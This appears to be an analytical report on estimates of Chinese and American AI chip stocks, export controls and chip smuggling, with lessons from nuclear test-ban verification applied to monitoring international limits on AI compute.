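- **Value for money.** Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. Nvidia's chip then does 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, but the two are tied on bandwidth per dollar. A slightly lower price for the 950DT would put Huawei ahead.
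- **Size of a single system.** Huawei links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips into one system, with about 295 H100e in total. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, which at 2.5 H100e each come to about 180. Huawei's system is larger, but it fills 16 racks and Huawei can make far fewer of them.

Both units measure a chip's performance from its specifications. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, whereas its specifications suggest about 77%. This error makes only the Chinese total too high, so it does not cancel when the two totals are compared.

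### Is Huawei falling further behind Nvidia?

McGuire deliberately used production numbers for Huawei that were double the highest public estimates, and still found it losing ground:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips (million) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia chips (million) | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's chip output in this table rises from 18% of Nvidia's to 40% by number of chips, but its share of computing power falls because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire calculated from both companies' published plans that Nvidia's best chip would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

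Theoft-made claim that Huawei is behind Nvidia would hold up under a much larger error in the estimates than the claim that it is falling further behind. To match Nvidia in 2027, Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips, 50 times the number McGuire assumed. He writes that even a hundredfold increase from 2025 would not get Huawei to half of Nvidia's computing power, which fits the table, since 80 million chips would be about 40%. But Huawei would need only 10 million chips in 2027, or 2.5 times his assumption, to stay at 5% of Nvidia's computing power. An error of 25% would be enough to erase the decline in that percentage between 2025 and 2026.

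Estimates of Huawei's output are commonly off by 25%, but an error repeated every year cancels out of the trend. When McGuire halved his production numbers for all three years, Huawei's share still fell, from just under 3% to 1%.

McGuire's high assumption, that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, soon became the usual estimate. Epoch AI now gives the same figure, and Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000. Huawei was still far behind, although the point figure had doubled.

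Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips in 2026, or 3.8% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. The figure for 2025 is about 5.4%, if four-fifths of Nvidia's chips were Blackwells, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s. Huawei's output is therefore probably lower relative to Nvidia's in 2026 than in 2025. But at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, the 2026 figure would be 6%, which is higher than in 2025.

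Claims about the absolute gap between American and Chinese compute are safer. The gap grew from about 9 million H100e in 2025 to 22 million in 2026. To stop it growing, Huawei would have had to make more than 13 million H100e, about 15 times its estimated output.

After 2026 the forecast depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much of it as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and will get nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined lead of about 200 to one. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 times, for a combined lead of about 100 to one. Huawei's share based on Chinese memory alone would therefore rise from about 0.5% to 1%. Its overall share would fall towards 1% only because it is using up its foreign memory.

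Smuggling could change the size of the gap but would probably leave Nvidia ahead of Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would have as much as Nvidia but still produce only a ninth as much computing power. The 1% scenario may also be too low because it leaves out Huawei's chips with slower memory, which make up half of its units in 2026 and by themselves come to about 1.6% of Nvidia's output.

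Patel and colleagues were more impressed by China's factories. They expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs that year if it had enough memory. Those chips would provide about 3.8 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output. Huawei would need to make 30 million 910Cs to match Nvidia.

Patel and colleagues also forecast that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. That directional forecast now looks wrong. Epoch AI expects nearly twice as many as in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reports that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. Most of the expected increase comes from the chips with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had left out.

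### Did smugglers bring in more than legal buyers?

Zakaria concluded that China had probably imported as much compute illegally as legally, with median estimates of 452,000 H100e smuggled and 460,000 imported legally. Because these medians are so close, the chance that smuggling was larger is about 50%. With Epoch AI's higher median of 660,000 H100e for smuggled compute, the chance is about 75%.

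Epoch AI instead compares smuggled chips with the combined total of legal imports and Chinese-made chips, roughly 1.2 million H100e. By the same arithmetic, the chance that smugglers brought in more than that is about 13%. It is therefore unlikely that most of China's chips are smuggled, though China may well have smuggled more than it imported legally. But if each H20 counts as an H100, legal imports alone come to 1.7 million, more than the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling.

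The growth of smuggling also depends on the unit:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI, H100e | 159,000 | 480,000 | 3 times |
| CNAS, then Zakaria, chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 1.6 times |
| CNAS, then Zakaria, H100e | 103,000 | 312,000 | 3 times |

Computing power grew faster than the number of chips because smugglers switched to Blackwells. Both sets of estimates use the same method, so their agreement on "three times" is only weak evidence for that figure. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for 2024 (64,000 to 419,000 H100e) and 2025 (189,000 to 1.29 million H100e) overlap. If the errors are independent, smuggled compute could have shrunk by a fifth or grown almost twelvefold. There is about a 91% chance that it grew at all, and about a 73% chance that the number of chips did.

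Errors that stayed the same in both years would cancel out, making the growth estimate more certain. But the evidence changed between the two years. Journalists published fewer counts of vendors in 2025, while prosecutors and reporters uncovered much larger individual cases.

### Does a lead in chips mean a lead in AI?

McGuire writes that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a country is about 13 months behind if its rival has five times as much compute, and about eight months behind if its rival has 2.6 times as much. This is only a rough guide, since it assumes that both countries use the same share of their chips for training and get equally good models from the same compute. McGuire himself thinks that China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, data, algorithms and electricity.

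National totals are also a poor guide to what one company can do. At the end of 2025, the American developer xAI had about as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China, 660,000 H100e. A Chinese company could match that with less than a quarter of the 2.8 million that Zakaria counted. The obstacle, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, is that Huawei's chips are spread among many developers and often have defects, which makes training at the largest scale difficult but not impossible.

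Some evidence suggests that the shortage matters. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, although that also reflects prices and how many customers will pay. The American lead in chips is probably an advantage in building AI systems, but nobody can reliably say how many months ahead a five-to-one lead in chips puts the United States.

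### The number that Congress heard

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told Congress that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire compares this with reports from people familiar with Huawei's plans, who expected 300,000 to 400,000. The later estimates of about 800,000 are four times the Commerce Department's figure.

The error hardly affected the judgement of whether Huawei could rival Nvidia. Even if all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would amount to under 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025. The later estimate gives a share of about 5%.

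The difference between estimates of Huawei's output mattered much more for deciding how many American chips to sell. The Commerce Department later approved exports of nearly 880,000 chips to China, most of them probably equivalent to about one H100 each. That was almost six times Huawei's 2025 output by the department's own estimate but 1.7 times by Epoch AI's, so an official judging how much the sales would strengthen China needed a range.

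Numbers can also change as people repeat them. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis, the firm where Patel works, with an estimate that Huawei would complete 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues' figure for that year is far higher. McGuire's range is close to their 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. He may have been using another SemiAnalysis estimate, but someone who read only his summary would think the firm agreed with the government.

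### The argument over the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory bandwidth. Fear of Huawei was one reason. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* describes written remarks in which Huang accepts some limits for national security but argues that a complete ban would push China to build its own industry. He thinks Chinese companies will depend on American technology if they can buy American chips, and will help Huawei improve if they can't. Nvidia would also profit from the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

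McGuire draws the opposite conclusion from Huawei's weakness. He argues that if Huawei cannot make enough chips, the controls are working, and every H200 gives China computing power it could not produce itself. He calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

His 3 million was a scenario meant to show what large exports would do, and as a forecast it was far too high. It depended on decisions that governments had not yet made, as did Cold War estimates of how many missiles Soviet factories could build. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the Commerce Department approved less than a third of the 3 million, and that Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it asked for. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms,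 including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Tencent got permission to buy 150,000.

Then the Chinese government delayed the chips. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing began to admit some in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The chips kept outside add to the compute that Chinese companies can use, but not to the compute located in mainland China.

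Beijing's restrictions weaken Huang's argument, because Chinese companies cannot become dependent on chips that their own government keeps out. McGuire thinks Beijing probably refused earlier American chips as a negotiating tactic. If he is right, it may let in many more later. The main disagreement is about how fast Huawei would improve with and without American competition, and chip counts cannot settle that.

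Even the number of H200s sold is uncertain. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. But Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from licensed sales of this generation of chips to China in the quarter to October. In the previous quarter, these sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. The two quarters' sales total at most about $3.5 billion, or under $6,000 for each of the 600,000 chips, while Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases values H100s at about $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

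### The rules in December 2026

American companies may still apply to sell H200s and similar chips to China. A January 2026 rule lets officials decide case by case, requires testing in the United States, and limits shipments to half the quantity shipped to American customers. Officials can enforce that limit using the seller's records, without estimating how many chips China has. But in November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

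A separate rule, in effect since 19 November, restricts chip rentals, the largest and least certain part of Zakaria's total. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule can also cover chips already in a data centre if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies.

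Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, which is less than 0.1% of the compute that Zakaria thinks Chinese companies rent. The government defined the threshold by arithmetic speed, so 750 H100s count the same as about 5,000 H20s, even though the H20s could run far more copies of a finished model.

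Congress is now asking how banned chips reached China. On 1 December Nvidia's Jensen Huang answered House members' questions behind closed doors. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that he acknowledged some American AI chips had been diverted to China, but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. Hindustan Times' *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* quotes Representative Gregory Meeks as saying that Huang agreed "some Nvidia chips" had been diverted. Neither article gives the number of chips diverted. AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to answer questions on 17 December.

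The remote-access rule may eventually lead to better numbers, because under it exporters are expected to keep records of whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own a data centre's customers. The American cloud providers would not give Zakaria similar information.

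## Can such estimates show whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit?

Suppose that country B has agreed to hold no more than 1 million AI chips, and country A's analysts estimate that it has 1.2 million. If they know B's stock only to within a factor of 4, there is about a 59% chance that B has broken the agreement. The same estimate would be 98% reliable if A, with 7.2 million chips of its own, only wanted to know whether it was ahead. The formula is the same, with the limit in place of A's stock:

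chance of a breach = Φ(ln(estimate / limit) / σ) = Φ(ln 1.2 / 0.84) ≈ 0.59

A limit is harder to check because it is a fixed number, so no errors cancel. Countries also tend to build up to the limits they accept, which leaves the true number close to the line. Better measurement helps a lot:

| 90% range | Chance of a breach if the estimate is 1.2 million | Estimate needed for a 95% chance of a breach | Estimate needed for a 95% chance of compliance |
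|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 | 59% | 4 million | 250,000 |
| Factor of 2 | 67% | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Factor of 1.3 | 87% | 1.3 million | 770,000 |

These chances assume that A had no view about B's honesty beforehand. If B usually keeps its agreements, a breach is less likely than the table shows. If B has exactly 1 million chips, about half of A's estimates will still be above the limit.

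### From seismic waves to kilotons

The United States had to rely on uncertain estimates to judge whether Soviet nuclear tests kept to an agreed limit. In July 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The limit took effect in March 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty for years, but both said they would keep to it.

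An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, much as an earthquake does. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains how American analysts used them. They measured the size of the waves at stations that were usually more than 2,000 km away, corrected for distance and took the logarithm to get a magnitude. They then converted the magnitude to a yield, using explosions whose yield they knew. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large tests at the American site in Nevada:

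log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

By this formula a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of 5.7, and each extra 0.1 raises the yield by a third.

The formula does not work for Soviet tests without a correction. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot, perhaps even partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy in the waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, so it transmits waves much better. The same bomb therefore registered a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada, and analysts had to subtract something from each Soviet magnitude before using the formula. The largest Soviet tests had a magnitude of 5.8 just after the limit took effect and reached 6.2 in later years. Their yields depend heavily on the correction:

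| Correction | Yield at magnitude 5.8 (kilotons) | Yield at magnitude 6.2 (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 630 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 73 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 55 | 173 |

The yield roughly triples in every row. Analysts could be confident that the largest Soviet tests had grown about threefold, because the correction cancels when they compare tests at the same site. But the correction still affects any comparison between a test and a limit of 150 kilotons.

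Seismologists worked out the correction without knowing the size of any Soviet bomb. Some waves travel along the surface and mostly miss the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh compared both kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests and found that the deep waves, uncorrected, gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. A correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree at Semipalatinsk. Hot rock also delays waves, so seismologists could estimate the correction separately from the arrival times that Soviet observatories published. The result was again 0.45, give or take 0.02.

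Evernden and Marsh's third check used American intelligence estimates, which put the warheads on several new Soviet missiles at 300 to 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 puts five large tests at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya at 600 to 800 kilotons, but they knew of no Soviet warhead of that size. A correction of 0.35 puts the tests at 400 to 500 kilotons, within the intelligence range. This check is weaker than the others because it assumes that the Soviets tested these warheads at full yield.

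As with the CIA's rouble conversion ratios, the error affected every item in the total. Evernden and Marsh calculated that correcting it reduced the estimated combined yield of all Soviet underground tests from 59 megatons to 19.

### Did the Soviet Union cheat?

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Critics and supporters of the charge both thought that politics had distorted the correction. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed that the Carter administration had introduced the correction in 1977 to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and that it made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons appear legal. Evernden and Marsh thought the correction was too small. They wrote that the government chose 0.2 in 1977 although the evidence already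 pointed to at least 0.40, and that the accusation of cheating depended on this choice.

Whatever the motives were, Evernden and Marsh had the better case about the size of the correction, because two separate kinds of evidence, surface waves and arrival times, agree. But even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest Soviet tests after 1978 came out at 155 to 195 kilotons, averaging about 175, which is above the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh suspected small errors in the formula or unusual local rock, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Another 0.05 of correction would bring 175 kilotons down to about 150, so a tiny error could account for the average excess.

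Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations of the treaty.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. Random error would produce this pattern. If a country carries out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and the 95% range for each estimate is a factor of 2, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be estimated at 225 kilotons or more. Statistical studies, including one by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons.

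A Defense Department official told senators in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. If measurements are uncertain by a factor of 2, a 300-kiloton test has less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less. The chance that three such tests would all measure that low is about one in 64,000, so a government that cheats repeatedly will probably get caught.

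That reassurance applies only to random errors. If American analysts had made the correction too large, every Soviet test would have looked smaller than it was, and a hundred tests would have been no more reliable a guide than one. A government that knew of such an error could also have planned around it, which it can't do with random errors. Money and effort were therefore better spent on finding the right correction than on making each reading a little more precise.

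### Measuring at the test site

Averaging several seismic estimates could remove part of the uncertainty from a distance. At the Nevada site, three seismic methods had 95% ranges of a factor of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13. Their errors were independent, so a weighted average of the three was accurate to within a factor of 1.33. But a difference in geology between the Nevada and Soviet sites may bias all the seismic methods in the same way, and averaging can't remove that bias. Correcting for it required measuring a Soviet explosion on site.

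The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of every test above 50 kilotons with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a second hole, drilled beside the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up and shortens the electrical circuit. Instruments at the surface record how fast this happens, and engineers calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3.

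The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology could measure yields about as well as CORRTEX if the two countries first used CORRTEX on a few explosions at the Soviet site. Seismologists could then compare the true yields with their own estimates and set the correction for that site. After that, a foreign team would not have to attend every test. The seismic stations could also look for secret tests, which CORRTEX cannot measure because it works only on explosions the host has announced.

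In 1988 the American and Soviet governments tried on-site measurement together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Their scientists measured one explosion in Nevada in August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the experiments showed that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive.

They also gave seismologists a Soviet explosion that instruments had measured at close range. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (1989) combined two kinds of seismic wave and put the yield at 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues' *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (1990) used a different kind of wave, recorded at four stations within 750 km, and got 118. The year after the explosion, Soviet scientists published yields for some older tests, and Ringdal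 (1989) began to check them against recordings by a Norwegian observatory. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1990, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

In 1974 American officials had considered estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 good enough, but by 1987 they wanted a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people thought officials had picked this number because CORRTEX could meet it. Nobody had shown that the Soviet Union could gain anything important from the difference between the two standards.

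### How many inspections are enough?

How much doubt a country can tolerate about a rival's compliance is a political question. It divided the United States and the Soviet Union before the first test ban treaty in 1963, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Each year instruments picked up underground events in the Soviet Union that might have been earthquakes or bombs, and the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the sites.

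TIME records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew their offer, saying that the West only wanted to send spies. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, while the Soviets said they might accept two or three.

The numbers in the American proposal came from a rule of thumb of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, describes his talks with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections, while American scientists thought there might be 100, which would mean 20. Dean was willing to go down to eight or ten inspections because instruments were improving. He thought that a quota of three would in practice mean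 one, since the Americans could never risk having none left. Kuznetsov rejected any link between the number of events and the number of inspections.

Suppose that five of 60 unidentified events are secret tests, and that inspectors pick events at random. The chance of visiting at least one test is 23% with three inspections, 47% with seven and 69% with 12. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. But seismology cannot show whether a 23% or 47% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

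In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Wiesner told Kennedy that nearly three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas with few military secrets. As a compromise, he proposed 15 inspections over five years for the whole Soviet Union, with at most four in any one year, and another 10 for the Kuriles, with at most three in any one year. The Soviet government could have said that it had conceded an average of three a year for the country as a whole, while the Americans could have said that they could carry out up to seven in a single year.

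In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. Negotiators finished the treaty in three weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where a single detected explosion of any size is a breach, so nobody had to measure a yield or agree on a quota. But the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground.

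### Limits on AI compute

Several groups have since proposed international agreements that would limit the computing power used for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Of the four that set thresholds, the strictest would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the loosest would allow a thousand times as many. Two of the four also cap processing speed, one at the equivalent of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 H100s (GPUs that Nvidia sells for AI) and the other at 50,000 to 100,000, with the exact number depending on numerical precision. Monitoring would start much lower, in one proposal at 16 H100s.

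These thresholds concern what someone does with a group of chips, not how many a country has in total. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips are, because anyone with enough unmonitored chips could break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore look at how a government or international body could track new chips, get countries to declare the ones they already have, and monitor the sites where the chips run.

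Tracking would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

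This picture leaves out SMIC and the Chinese factories that make high-bandwidth memory for Huawei, so tracking would also depend on inspectors getting access to those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten want production to stop at any factory that inspectors cannot track, but do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

An agreement would need to define which existing chips countries must declare when they join. By Zakaria's April figures, China had about 1.8 million H100e on its own territory and 2.8 million including chips rented abroad, so it would have exceeded a limit of 2 million only if the rented chips counted.

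Inspectors could then stay at the declared sites, with cameras and with meters on the power supply and network links. They could ask a company to repeat a sample of its declared work, to show that it had told the truth about what the chips did. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work, although they left out legal and commercial obstacles.

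Experts disagree about how much of the checking chips could do themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that some think chips with built-in checks could reach mass production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think such checks can never work between rival states. The board describes a simpler first step, in which AI developers announce large training runs to a government or an international body, and data centre owners confirm the announcement before providing the chips.

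A declaration makes the analysts' job easier because a single large undeclared site proves a breach, even if nobody knows the country's total. Without a declaration, analysts must estimate the whole stock and compare it with the limit.

### Could inspectors find an undeclared site?

Sites that nobody has tried to hide are mostly detectable if they have the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips or more, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, a computer program that searched for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000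 above 0.1 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), though they think the upper end would be difficult. The evidence for these numbers is thin. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also say they did not study concealment enough to be precise about it.

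Sales records set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, but that last figure is a judgement. Knowing which company owns a chip also does not establish where the chip is.

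An estimate of China's total stock would not expose a hidden site. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100e wide, or 13 times the size of the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out. If 100,000 H100e were moved from the declared stock to a secret building, the published totals would not change. Somebody would have to find the building, or an employee would have to report it, which is why several of the proposals include protection for whistleblowers.

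Finding a data centre does not establish how many chips it holds. If an agreement capped each site at 100,000 H100e, satellite images could not show whether Huawei's data centre at Horinger complied, because Cottier and Bye's 90% range for it runs from 36,000 to 141,000. An inspector inside the building could count the chips, just as CORRTEX could measure the yield of a nuclear test that seismologists had already detected.

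### How much would hidden chips matter?

AI 2040, a scenario in which governments agree to slow AI development, includes a covert project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips (500,000 H100e). In this scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that is used for AI research. The project therefore has about 0.25% of the world's compute, or 0.5% of the compute used for research. AI 2040 predicts that the project would progress very slowly as a result, and that other countries would very likely, though not certainly, detect a project of this size.

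A covert project with 500,000 H100e would have a tiny share of the world's compute, but about three-quarters as much as xAI had at the end of 2025. Its share is the relevant measure if the danger is falling behind a rival. But if the danger is that anyone builds a particular kind of system at all, it matters whether 500,000 H100e are enough to build it, and a larger stock elsewhere offers less protection.

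How urgently inspectors must find a smaller site also depends on the agreed limit. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. Inspectors would have to find such a site almost at once to enforce a limit of 10²⁴, whereas it would be a minor concern if the limit were 10²⁷.

Better algorithms let a small stock of chips do more. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much as chips and data centres, and that other countries can hardly see them. Its example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had cost much less than its American rivals. If the compute needed for a dangerous system halved every year, then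 after five years a site with 10,000 H100e could do what takes 320,000 today.

AI 2040 assumes that few new algorithms leak to its covert project, which is partly why the project progresses slowly. Under the agreement it describes, countries deliberately rely on more compute for progress and as little as possible on new ideas that others could copy. A covert project with the same chips would be much more dangerous if it received good ideas from outside. One reader objected that a long pause would use up the lead of the countries that obeyed it. The writers replied that lie detectors and better monitoring would make everyone confident by 2040 that no covert project existed. AI Frontiers criticised another plan for relying on verification tools that do not exist yet, and the same objection applies here.

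Nuclear negotiators could wait to lower a limit until they were able to verify the lower one, but AI negotiators may not have that option. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a test limit that seismologists could already check, then lowering it as their instruments improved. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a limit on compute would have to fall as algorithms improve, even if inspectors had not become better at finding small sites.

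Mistakes in either direction could be serious. AI Frontiers was responding to a proposal that countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Under such a policy, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly. It might also miss a breakthrough that needed few chips.

The relative harm of these mistakes determines when a government should act on an estimate. Suppose again that the limit is 1 million chips and the estimate has a factor-of-4 range. If missing a breach is nine times as bad as a false alarm, A should act once the chance of a breach passes 10%, which happens at an estimate of 340,000 chips. If a false alarm is nine times as bad, A should wait for a 90% chance, or an estimate of 2.9 million. Two governments that agree on the limit and the evidence could still disagree about whether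 to act on almost any estimate between these two figures. A could reasonably request an inspection on weak evidence, though, because a mistaken request does far less harm than mistaken sabotage.

### Which rules need a count?

An agreement can avoid much of this difficulty if its rules depend on facts that inspectors are able to establish:

| Rule | What would show a breach | Does it need a total? |
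|---|---|---|
| No undeclared site above 10,000 H100e | One such site | No |
| No production of new AI chips | One working production line | No |
| B must have less compute than A | B ahead of A | Only if the two are close |
| Sales to B must stay below half of sales to A | The sellers' records | Yes, of sales |
| No training run above 10²⁵ operations | Measurements at the site | Yes, of each run |
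| B may hold no more than 1 million H100e | B's whole stock | Yes |

Checking the first two rules requires only evidence that something exists, as it did with the 1963 treaty. The checks can still fail if nobody finds the site or the factory, but a discovery leaves little to argue about. The limit on training runs resembles the 150-kiloton limit, because inspectors have to measure each run and will probably need access to the site to do it well.

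A directional judgement could be used to check a rule about who is ahead, since errors that affect the estimates for both countries would partly cancel. Compliance is harder to check if the agreement also sets a ratio. If analysts estimate that country A has five times as much compute as country B, they have the order wrong only if the estimated ratio is more than 5 times too high. But under a rule that B must stay below half of A's total, B would be in breach if the estimated ratio were more than 2.5 times too high.

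A freeze on a rival's chip stock would be hard to check, even though it seems to require only a judgement about direction. Analysts can see that China's stock is growing now because it is adding hundreds of thousands of chips a year. Under a freeze, they would be looking for an increase of perhaps a few percent, and a change in how well they could see the stock might easily shift their estimate by more than that. Freezing production and imports would be safer, because inspectors could check factories and shipments without estimating the stock twice.
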